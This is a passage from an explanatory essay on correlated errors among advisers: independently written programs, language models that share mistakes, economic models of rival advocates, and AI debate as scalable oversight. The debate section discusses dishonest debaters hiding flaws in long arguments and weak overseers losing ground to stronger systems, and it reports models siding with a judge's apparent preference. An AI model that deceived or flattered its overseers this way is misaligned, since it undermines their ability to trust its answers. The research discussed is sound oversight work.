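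Research on working teams is also less encouraging about conflict. In a meta-analysis, De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse, with an average correlation of about −0.23. The disagreement may not have caused the poor performance, since people on a failing team have more to argue about. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that benefits measured in hour-long studies of strangers will last among colleagues who work together for years.

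Kohelet reports that Shlomi Binder, who took over Aman in 2024, decided to overhaul the devil's advocate unit. With more staff, the unit could search for its own evidence instead of only commenting on evidence others had gathered. It could also choose when to object, attach a probability to each warning and keep a record of the results. A minister could then see how often the unit had been right, and would have some reason to read its next paper before dismissing it as routine dissent.

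## Independently built software and AI models that make the same mistakes

In 2023 Hamas deceived both of the Israeli agencies that watched Gaza, so both made the same mistake. Programmers rarely have an enemy who deceives them all, so in the late 1970s some engineers hoped that programmers who wrote the same program separately would make different mistakes. In their method, called N-version programming, several programmers each write a program from one specification, all the programs run on the same data, and the computer accepts the majority's answer. This works much like Yan Ying's three men.

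Using several separately written programs makes a system much more reliable if they fail independently. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would produce a wrong majority only about three times in a million. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 aircraft, and Swedish railways used a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg. When the two programs disagreed, the Airbus system disconnected itself and the railway signals turned red. Neither response would be triggered if both programs made the same mistake.

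### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that the failures would be independent. They suspected that people solving a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone. They describe their test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

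1. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with each other.
2. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different 200, so that this step would not remove the same faults from all of them.
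3. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. For each case they compared a program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any difference counted as a failure.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would have, and on some cases eight failed at once. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, the chance of even one such case in a million runs would have been less than one in a trillion. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

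A later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, also gave the average failure rate of three programs voting together.

| | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 700 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1.5 |
| Majority of three, as observed | about 40 |

Voting therefore prevented about 94% of failures, but more than 25 times as many remained as would be expected if failures were independent.

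### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never speak to each other can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 3.5% of inputs are hard, that each program fails on 2% of the hard ones, and that no program ever fails on the rest. On any particular input, one program's failure makes another's no more likely. Each program fails on 0.035 × 0.02 = 0.07% of all inputs, and the majority of three fails on

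0.035 × (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³) = 0.0041%,

or 41 in a million, about what Knight and Leveson observed. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the others are more likely to have failed too. The real inputs must have varied more than in this example, since eight programs sometimes failed at once.

The students' questionnaires support this explanation, because the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. Programs could also fail together without containing the same fault. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults in detail. Many looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code. For instance, if three radar points lie in a straight line, one programmer might miscalculate an angle and another the radius of a circle, so both programs fail on the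 same input.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs that must be extremely reliable fail independently. Two such programs would hardly ever fail during any test an engineer had time to finish. A government has the same difficulty with surprise attacks, which are too rare to show how often its advisers miss the same ones.

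### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and thought stricter methods would have removed most of the faults before the million runs began. In their own study, six programs in six different languages had 82 faults before their acceptance tests, and only one pair was identical.

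Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count. A vote goes wrong when most of the programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults look alike, and the UCLA group had not tested how often that happened. They also pointed out that their students' programs failed less often than those in earlier UCLA experiments.

The critics' best evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The programmers used methods close to those the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, worked on the study. Like the 1986 experiment, it found that failures were not independent. A single program failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and at least two programs in a group of three failed together on 0.02%. If failures had been independent, that second figure would have been about 0.01%, so shared failures only doubled the rate, a much smaller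 excess than in 1986. The critics may have been partly right that better methods reduce shared failures. But the NASA programs solved a different problem and failed more often individually, so the comparison between the two experiments is rough.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a later paper, explains why engineers had expected so much from redundant software. Spare hardware works well because parts wear out independently. Software fails because of design mistakes instead, and people who design the same thing may make the same mistakes.

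Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, so few engineers outside safety-critical industries tried it. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest now that language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can write programs cheaply. People can also ask two or three of these models questions or get advice from them, and researchers have measured how often the models make the same mistakes.

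### When two models are both wrong

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They took the answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by scores on multiple-choice tests.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
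|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

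Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two that were each one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 points. Kim and colleagues also cite separate work by Shashwat Goel and others, who found with a different measure that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, people who consult only the best models will get less variety as the models improve.

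But random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question's three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of those who get it wrong. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they will pick the same option 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. Much of the agreement on Helm could come from tempting options that would mislead people too.

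In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter standard. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On average, pairs still shared more mistakes than these estimates predicted. Their measure also counts cases where two models fail on the same hard questions, so the extra agreement need not come from similar training.

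Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the effect of accuracy. Suppose the official answer is wrong on 5% of questions, and every model gives the true answer to these and is marked wrong. Suppose also that any two models share half of their genuine errors, and choose the same wrong option on a third of those. Two models that each score 80% would then give the same answer to 60% of the questions both were marked wrong on, and two that each score 90% would do so on 78%. The more accurate pair would agree more often only because faulty questions made up a larger share of the questions they were marked wrong on.

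If two models give the same wrong answer, for whatever reason, asking the second will not reveal the first one's mistake. The same problem affects models that check each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given.

They also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants the models rejected were probably unsuitable for the job, and 20 good human recruiters might also have rejected many of them.

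### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Many of the models on those leaderboards are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen mostly newer ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study doesn't report how often this would happen by chance. The majority answer of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right.

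Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for people who already know which model is best. Many people don't know, and voting can help them. The fifteen models averaged 74.6%, and the majority did better than eleven of them, so someone who would otherwise have picked a model at random gained almost ten points on average by using the majority's answer. Correlated errors still made the majority much less accurate than it could have been. If models with these scores had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

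At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study cites as evidence that the group collectively knew the answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each question had four options, so at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would have been right 98.7% of the time.

The study also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, and the groups matched accuracy more closely than developer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company. This is partly arithmetic, because two models that are right on 90.5% and 86.9% of questions must agree on at least 77.4%, whatever causes their errors.

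Some of the hardest questions were unfair. A few depended on a document the models had not received, and another on a court ruling issued after their training. One answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Models will fail together on such questions even if they have nothing else in common.

### Three models on a radiology question

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. They also formed four groups of three models and took each group's majority answer. The groups did better than the average model but, on average, slightly worse than their own best member.

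On 5.9% of the questions, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer. Since the majority was wrong on about 17% of the questions, roughly a third of its errors were unanimous. A doctor who took agreement as a sign of safety would have had no warning of these errors. When the models could read retrieved passages from a radiology reference site, the majority made fewer errors, but unanimous errors rose slightly to 6.5% of the questions. All three models read the same passages, so a misleading one could have affected them all.

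The models' confidence was also a weak warning of harmful errors. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how stable a model's answer was when they asked the same question repeatedly. It averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient.

As in the software experiment, failures clustered on a few hard questions. More than half of the 34 models made a dangerous error on each of the 15 worst questions, and all 34 got the worst one wrong. Good evidence helped far more than voting. When a clinician supplied a short explanation that supported the correct answer, the models' average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinician knew the answer when writing it, so no hospital could expect the same gain. But the result suggests that someone with a limited budget may do better to spend it on checking the evidence than on asking more models.

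### Three models forecasting events

Forecasts allow a closer comparison with the formula for the effective number of advisers, because each error is a number instead of a choice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, or 0.77 on average.

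With three advisers and r = 0.77, the effective number is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3 and concludes that the three models work as a single oracle with some noise.

However, a high correlation of this kind does not show that forecasters share a bias. Each forecaster's error is their forecast minus the same outcome, so the errors rise and fall together. If two people give a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin, each one's error is −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, even though neither could have made a better forecast.

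One can calculate the correlation to expect from good forecasters who share no evidence. Let V be the variance of the outcomes, v the variance of each person's forecasts, and B the average squared error (the Brier score).

1. Suppose that both forecasters are calibrated, so that events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other forecasts. The covariance of forecast and outcome (a measure of how far they vary together) is then v, and B = V − v.
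2. If the two have separate evidence, their forecasts are related only because both tend to follow the outcome. The covariance between the forecasts is v²/V.
3. The covariance between their errors is V − 2v + v²/V, which equals B²/V.
4. Dividing this by the variance of each error, B, gives a correlation of B/V.

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, and the three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. Two calibrated forecasters with that score and entirely separate evidence would therefore have an error correlation of at least 0.70. Spiro's 0.77 is only a little higher. The comparison is rough because the models were not well calibrated, but it leaves much less of the correlation to be explained by a shared bias.

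The effective number of 1.2 is still a fair guide to how little a user would gain by averaging the three forecasts. But averaging is not always the best way to combine forecasts. Suppose an event has even odds beforehand, and two forecasters with separate evidence each put it at 80%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 94%, but the average is still 80%.

A cleaner test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Within each group the outcome is always the same, so subtracting it does not change the correlation. Calibrated forecasters with separate evidence would then have a correlation of about zero. Any remaining correlation could still come from good evidence that both forecasters had seen.

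The same study contains better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

Spiro also compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors he says typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. He took this range from an earlier publication and did not measure it on the same questions. The correlation depends heavily on how predictable the questions are, so his claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's is weak. He used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are several generations old, so their correlation may not apply to the models people consult today.

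### Why models might share mistakes

Overlapping training text is the most obvious explanation. Developers train all the major models on large parts of the public internet, so a mistake that many websites repeat can reach every model. Spiro found some indirect evidence for this. On questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, human forecasters and the models overestimated the chance of events in similar topics. For technological events, both were too high by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned this tendency from people's writing. But the correlation of 0.87 between human and model errors rests on only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on questions that closed later.

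After this first stage, developers usually train models further on people's ratings of their answers. If raters at different companies prefer the same kinds of answer, this preference training could make the models more alike. According to Kim and colleagues, Wu and others found in 2024 that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data, and that preference training reduced the variety further. That study looked at variety within a single model, so it does not show that preference training makes different companies' models share errors.

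Some developers also train models on the output of other models. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made a model called Alpaca by training one of Meta's models on 52,000 examples generated with a model from OpenAI. A model trained to imitate another's answers can also learn its mistakes. This might explain why the models from Google and Writer agreed so closely, but a common origin that neither company announced might also explain it.

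Kim and colleagues have clearer evidence about models that share a design. On Hugging Face, models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than models with different ones. Two of Meta's models, one based on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

None of these studies separates the causes properly, because companies that use similar designs may also buy similar data and train on similar ratings. A direct test would be to build several models that differ in only one of these ways and compare their errors, but this would be very expensive with large models. Even models with entirely different training might fail together on hard questions, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

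### Choosing models that err differently

A somewhat weaker model can be worth consulting if it makes different mistakes, since shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give an example using a question from a medical test. Four models from different developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, got the question right by majority vote, while a group averaging 81% got it wrong because most of its members were GPT models that made the same error. They chose this example to illustrate the idea, so it does not show how often this happens.

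They proved that if models err independently, the best group of any given size consists of the most accurate models. The case for including a weaker model therefore depends entirely on correlated errors. They also calculated how far adding models can help. Suppose that every model has accuracy a, and that whether it errs depends on a hidden score with correlation ρ between models. However many models a user consults, the error rate cannot fall below

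Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each right 80% of the time, this limit is about 3% if ρ is 0.2 and about 12% if ρ is 0.5.

To choose a group, Turkmen and colleagues use models' past answers to questions whose correct answers are known.

1. Start with the model whose answers are most informative about the correct ones.
2. Add the model that provides the most further information, given the answers of those already in the group.
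3. Repeat until the group is as large as the budget allows.
4. Combine the answers according to what each pattern of answers has meant in the past, instead of counting votes.

On two sets of test questions and one set of film reviews, this method consistently beat choosing the most accurate models.

The last step can matter as much as the choice of models. In the earlier example of a council where two of three advisers are wrong on 45% of questions and nobody is wrong on the rest, an adviser who stands alone is always right, so a ruler who knew this pattern could follow him and never make a mistake. Real advisers' mistakes are much less regular, but a record of when each has been wrong can still be more useful than a vote.

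Such a record requires many past questions with known answers, and decision-makers often have few that resemble the one they face. Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors without using any such questions. They gave their 38 models 100 open-ended requests and compressed the answers with a program like those that shrink computer files. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, so the space saved is a measure of how similar two models' writing is. They adjusted this measure to remove similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

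Pairs of models whose writing was less alike tended to share fewer mistakes on ten separate sets of test questions. The most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar ones. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict this agreement. The relationship with writing was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was in the same direction in all ten sets. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether groups chosen by this method give better answers.

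## When opposed advocates help a judge who knows less

Advisers with opposed interests gain by exposing each other's mistakes. Models chosen because they err differently can outvote one another's mistakes but have no incentive to expose them. Economists have worked out when opposed interests help a listener who knows less than his advisers. It depends on whether the advisers can hide facts, invent them or avoid the work of finding them. AI researchers have since tried to give AI systems opposed interests by making them argue against each other.

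### Advisers who can hide facts but not falsify them

Suppose the governor of a frontier fort has a roll showing that he commands one, two, three, four or five thousand men. He wants the king to think the fort is strong. He can show the roll or withhold it, but he can't forge one. A governor with five thousand men will show his roll. A king who sees no roll can therefore assume four thousand men at most, so a governor with four thousand also does better to show his. The same reasoning applies to three thousand and then to two, until only a governor with one thousand has no reason to show his. The king therefore learns the true number even though his only adviser is biased.

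Economists call this unraveling. It requires a king who knows that the governor has a roll, knows which way he leans, and treats silence as bad news. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between advisers can make up for a king's lack of this knowledge or suspicion if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a treasurer with a copy of the roll wants to close the fort. If the king's estimate is too low, the governor gains by correcting it, and if it is too high, the treasurer does. The king can believe whatever roll he sees without working out what silence means.

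Competition alone is generally not enough for such a king, because both advisers may want to hide the same thing. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition for full disclosure: whatever the truth is, somebody must want it known. If the governor and the treasurer have both been selling the fort's grain, the king will see the rolls but not the grain accounts. Colbert and Fouquet may likewise have shared an interest in keeping quiet about Mazarin's profits.

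Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition makes people less informed. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug will probably work for them. Each company can publish a test that tells patients whether its own drug suits them.

- If neither publishes, each sells to 25% of patients.
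- If both publish, each sells to 34%.
- If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its silent rival to 40%, because patients who learn that the first drug won't work for them turn to the other.

Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. Two companies acting together would have published both tests. If each company could also test its rival's drug, both would have a reason to do so, and patients could learn everything. Rival advisers therefore need access to facts the other side would like to hide. Israel's Foreign Ministry had little access to such facts when it was supposed to check military intelligence.

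Adding advisers can also backfire when disclosing what they know is burdensome for them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that under some conditions each adviser then discloses less because others may disclose instead, so the listener can end up worse off than with fewer advisers.

### Advisers who can say anything

An adviser often has only an opinion to offer, with no document to support it. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied a ruler who consults two experts in turn, with the second hearing the first before speaking. Both experts know the truth but can say whatever they like, and each wants the ruler to do either more or less than he would choose himself. The ruler knows each expert's bias.

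Suppose the king must send between 0 and 100 regiments to a war, and every number is equally likely to be right. General A wants 2.5 regiments more than the right number, General B wants about 11 more, and the treasurer wants about 11 fewer.

The king can't trust an exact figure from General A, because A would add 2.5 to every figure if the king simply believed him. But the king can believe A about whether the right number lies between 0 and 10, 10 and 30, 30 and 60, or 60 and 100, and then send the midpoint of that range, which is 5, 20, 45 or 80. If the right number is exactly 10, A would like the king to send 12.5, which is halfway between 5 and 20, so A has no reason to prefer either range. If the right number is below 10, A prefers 5, and if it is just above 10, A prefers 20, so he has no reason to lie about which range it is in.

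This is Krishna and Morgan's main example with the numbers scaled up. Their results give the king's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) under the most informative arrangement of each kind they describe.

| Whom the king consults | Typical error, in regiments |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9 |
| General A | 9.1 |
| General B | 18.2 |
| General A, then General B, with both opinions affecting the decision | 15.7 |
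| The treasurer, then General B | 3.0 |

Consulting General B as well as General A makes the king worse off, unless he ignores B. If A exaggerates a little, B will not correct him, because B wants even more. To keep A honest when B is also advising, the king has to make the ranges very uneven, and the last one runs from 34 to 100. Krishna and Morgan proved that adding a second expert never helps if he is biased in the same direction as the first and at least as strongly.

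Pairing the treasurer with the same general works much better. Suppose the right number is 40, so General B would like 51. The king follows B if B asks for at least 22 more regiments than the treasurer does, and otherwise follows the treasurer. If the treasurer truthfully says 40, B can accept 40 or get at least 62. Both are 11 away from what he wants, so he has no reason to object. If the treasurer says 35, B can get 57, which he much prefers to 35. The treasurer then ends up with 57 regiments instead of 40, so he is better off telling the truth. This works whenever the right number is below about 78. Above that, the king can't threaten to send enough extra regiments, and he learns only that the number is high.

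The arrangement works only if the king knows B's leaning exactly and B agrees when he gains nothing by it. If both advisers were extreme enough to want 50 regiments more or fewer than the right number, neither would tell the king anything useful. In laboratory versions of such games, people playing the advisers exaggerate and people playing the ruler often use rules of thumb. The journal version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that the ruler may learn the whole truth if opposed experts can answer each other.

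The result for like-minded experts depends on the second expert hearing the first. A king who questions the two generals separately could follow the lower of their figures. Neither general would then gain by exaggerating if the other told the truth, since the king would use the truthful figure. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, note that two advisers with identical information can be enough for full disclosure even when neither can prove what he says. Bacon's private hearings would therefore help, unless the generals met beforehand and agreed to add the same amount.

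### Advisers who have to go and look

The cases so far involve advisers who already know the truth. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole asked how to get people to look for it. Their answer also explains why a ruler might hire two partisans rather than one fair-minded investigator.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) presents a simple form of the argument, in which a ruler can enlarge his army, shrink it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for enlarging it and evidence for shrinking it. He changes the army's size only if he sees evidence on one side and none on the other. He can't prove how hard anyone searched or how good the evidence was, so the rewards he promises can depend only on what he decides.

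If the judge's rewards depend on the decision he reaches, it is hard to get a single investigator to look for evidence on both sides. Evidence on both sides leads to the same decision as no evidence, so an investigator who has found a good argument for a larger army may lose his reward by looking for an argument against it. With two advocates, each one's reward depends on finding evidence for his own side.

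Suppose a search on either side costs 100 ducats and succeeds 40% of the time.

1. An advocate wins if he finds something and his opponent does not, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The ruler has to promise him 100 ÷ 0.24, or about 417 ducats, for winning. The expected payment is 100 ducats per advocate, or 200 for both searches.
2. A single investigator who plans to search both sides changes the decision with probability 2 × 0.24 = 48%. If he plans to search only one side, he changes it with probability 40%.
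3. The second search therefore raises his chance of a reward by only 8 percentage points. To make it worth another 100 ducats, the ruler must promise 100 ÷ 0.08 = 1,250 ducats whenever the decision changes.
4. He then expects to pay 0.48 × 1,250 = 600 ducats, three times what the advocates cost.

If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would persuade one person to search both sides. An investigator who can stop halfway is even harder to motivate, because he will stop once he finds something that changes the decision.

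Beniers and colleagues found that, when the search goes on for some time, an advocate gives up if his opponent finds evidence early, because he can no longer win outright. To keep him searching, the ruler must also pay him for preserving the status quo. Having the advocates search one after the other reduces the cost, but makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. Beniers and colleagues compare this with government budgets, in which ministries argue for spending before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

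The model assumes that the advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence. It also leaves out investigators who take pride in their work. Roosevelt's Budget Bureau, for example, looked at both sides of a spending request without being paid according to the result. But the argument makes it easier to understand why George preferred advocates with their own departments, because those officials had a reason to keep looking for evidence.

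### The proposal for AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied a similar idea to AI systems that know much more than the people they advise. In an AI debate, AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, described a simple version.

1. Both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
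2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

In "AI safety via debate", Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge. They hoped that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win would learn to tell the truth. They emphasised that this is an empirical claim, which could hold for some questions and fail for others.

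In one example, Alice and Bob advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds better to the judge. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument until one side has no reply. The judge doesn't compare beaches, prices and weather for every possible destination, because if there were a stronger objection to Bali, Alice should have raised it.

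A debate can also reduce a huge task to one that a judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks for her totals for the two halves, 1 to 500 and 501 to 1,000. If they add up to 170, at least one must be false, and Bob chooses a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could in theory settle far harder questions than he could by checking a single answer.

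*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses weaknesses in the original theory of debate. Under that theory, the honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to win, and the systems being discussed could not behave randomly. The paper's new rules let an honest debater win with a manageable amount of work, even against a dishonest one who does far more.

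Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can offer a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. If an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% certain, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but have no single step to attack. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the opponent can answer by estimating how likely the steps are to be true. It protects the honest side only if tiny changes in those estimates would not change the conclusion.

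Debate was originally a way to train an AI system more than to consult one. Irving and colleagues wrote that after training, a user could take the opening answer and skip the debate. That user would again be hearing from one adviser, trusting that a rival had kept it honest in training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) nevertheless describes debate as a scheme for safely receiving advice from very capable AI systems, and most experiments have let the judge read the arguments.

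### What judges gained

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and a third, the judge, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one it had to name in advance. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and picked the right side 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen in a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten. When the program arguing against the correct digit did not have to commit to one wrong digit, the judge was right less often, 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

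The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not change them, and Milgrom and Roberts made the same assumption about facts. Later experiments with written questions partly kept this restriction. Usually, the debaters have read a short story and the judge has not. Debate shows its largest advantage when compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

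Early results conflicted. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer such questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues, using human debaters, reported that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 team attributed the difference between the two studies to its longer debates and to its judges, who could ask questions and could not see the story at all.

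In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue over several rounds for different answers to questions about a story the judges could not read. A tool marked the debaters' quotations as genuine if they appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which is encouraging because more persuasive debaters could also have been better at misleading them.

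Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on a wider range of questions, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped on questions about stories that only the debaters had read, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information and was worse at reasoning.

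This pattern fits the economists' models. A judge can use a genuine quotation to settle a dispute about a story, but a dispute about a proof may leave him with two arguments he can't check. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because an adviser told to defend a wrong answer half the time is worse than most advisers people would choose.

The models in those studies are now old, but more recent work has not settled the matter. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four contests in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden faults in code, and a war game. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. On the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, a player with that lead wins about ten games in eleven. The estimated success rate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other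 three. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), all of these rates fall as the overseen system grows stronger. That paper tests whether debate, consultancy or reading only the answer lets a weak judge mark a stronger model's answers most accurately for use in training, and its title states that debate helps.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a less favourable result for AI judges. It reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, all about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. The experimenters controlled for the chance that a judge already knew the answer. People's judgments improved after a debate, and tended to improve more when they were less confident. The weaker models did not correct themselves in the same way.

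The two 2026 papers need not contradict each other, since judging a proposed answer differs from correcting an existing belief. But many studies, including Kenton's, use weak models in place of people because they are cheap. If people respond to debate differently, those studies may poorly predict what a minister or manager would gain from it.

Irving and colleagues worried that people judging a debate might side with whichever advocate confirmed their existing beliefs. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested this in 2025 with disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with a single adviser, but people who began with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did.

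### A side to argue and a stake in the answer

General B and the treasurer argue because they want different numbers of regiments. When a user tells one language model to argue for a merger and another against it, neither model gains or loses from the merger. They argue the positions they were assigned, as Eisenhower's Solarium teams did.

Assigning systems to opposing sides can matter more when they are trained to win. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, each system is rewarded for winning, so training favours finding flaws in the opponent's case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this by training models on debates against copies of themselves. Judges became more accurate after this training, but not after a lone consultant was trained to persuade. Ordinary chat assistants have mostly been trained to give answers that people like, so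 when told to debate, they may produce the form of an argument without doing much to win it.

Models seem to argue differently for what they believe, or at least for the answers they would otherwise give. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes experiments on subjective questions. The experimenters first measured which side each model favoured, then told it about the judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge seemed to prefer, even when they had favoured the other, much as Bacon's counsellors told their king what he wanted to hear. But they were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favoured. People respond similarly to sincere dissent, although the judge in these experiments did not have to know that the debater was sincere.

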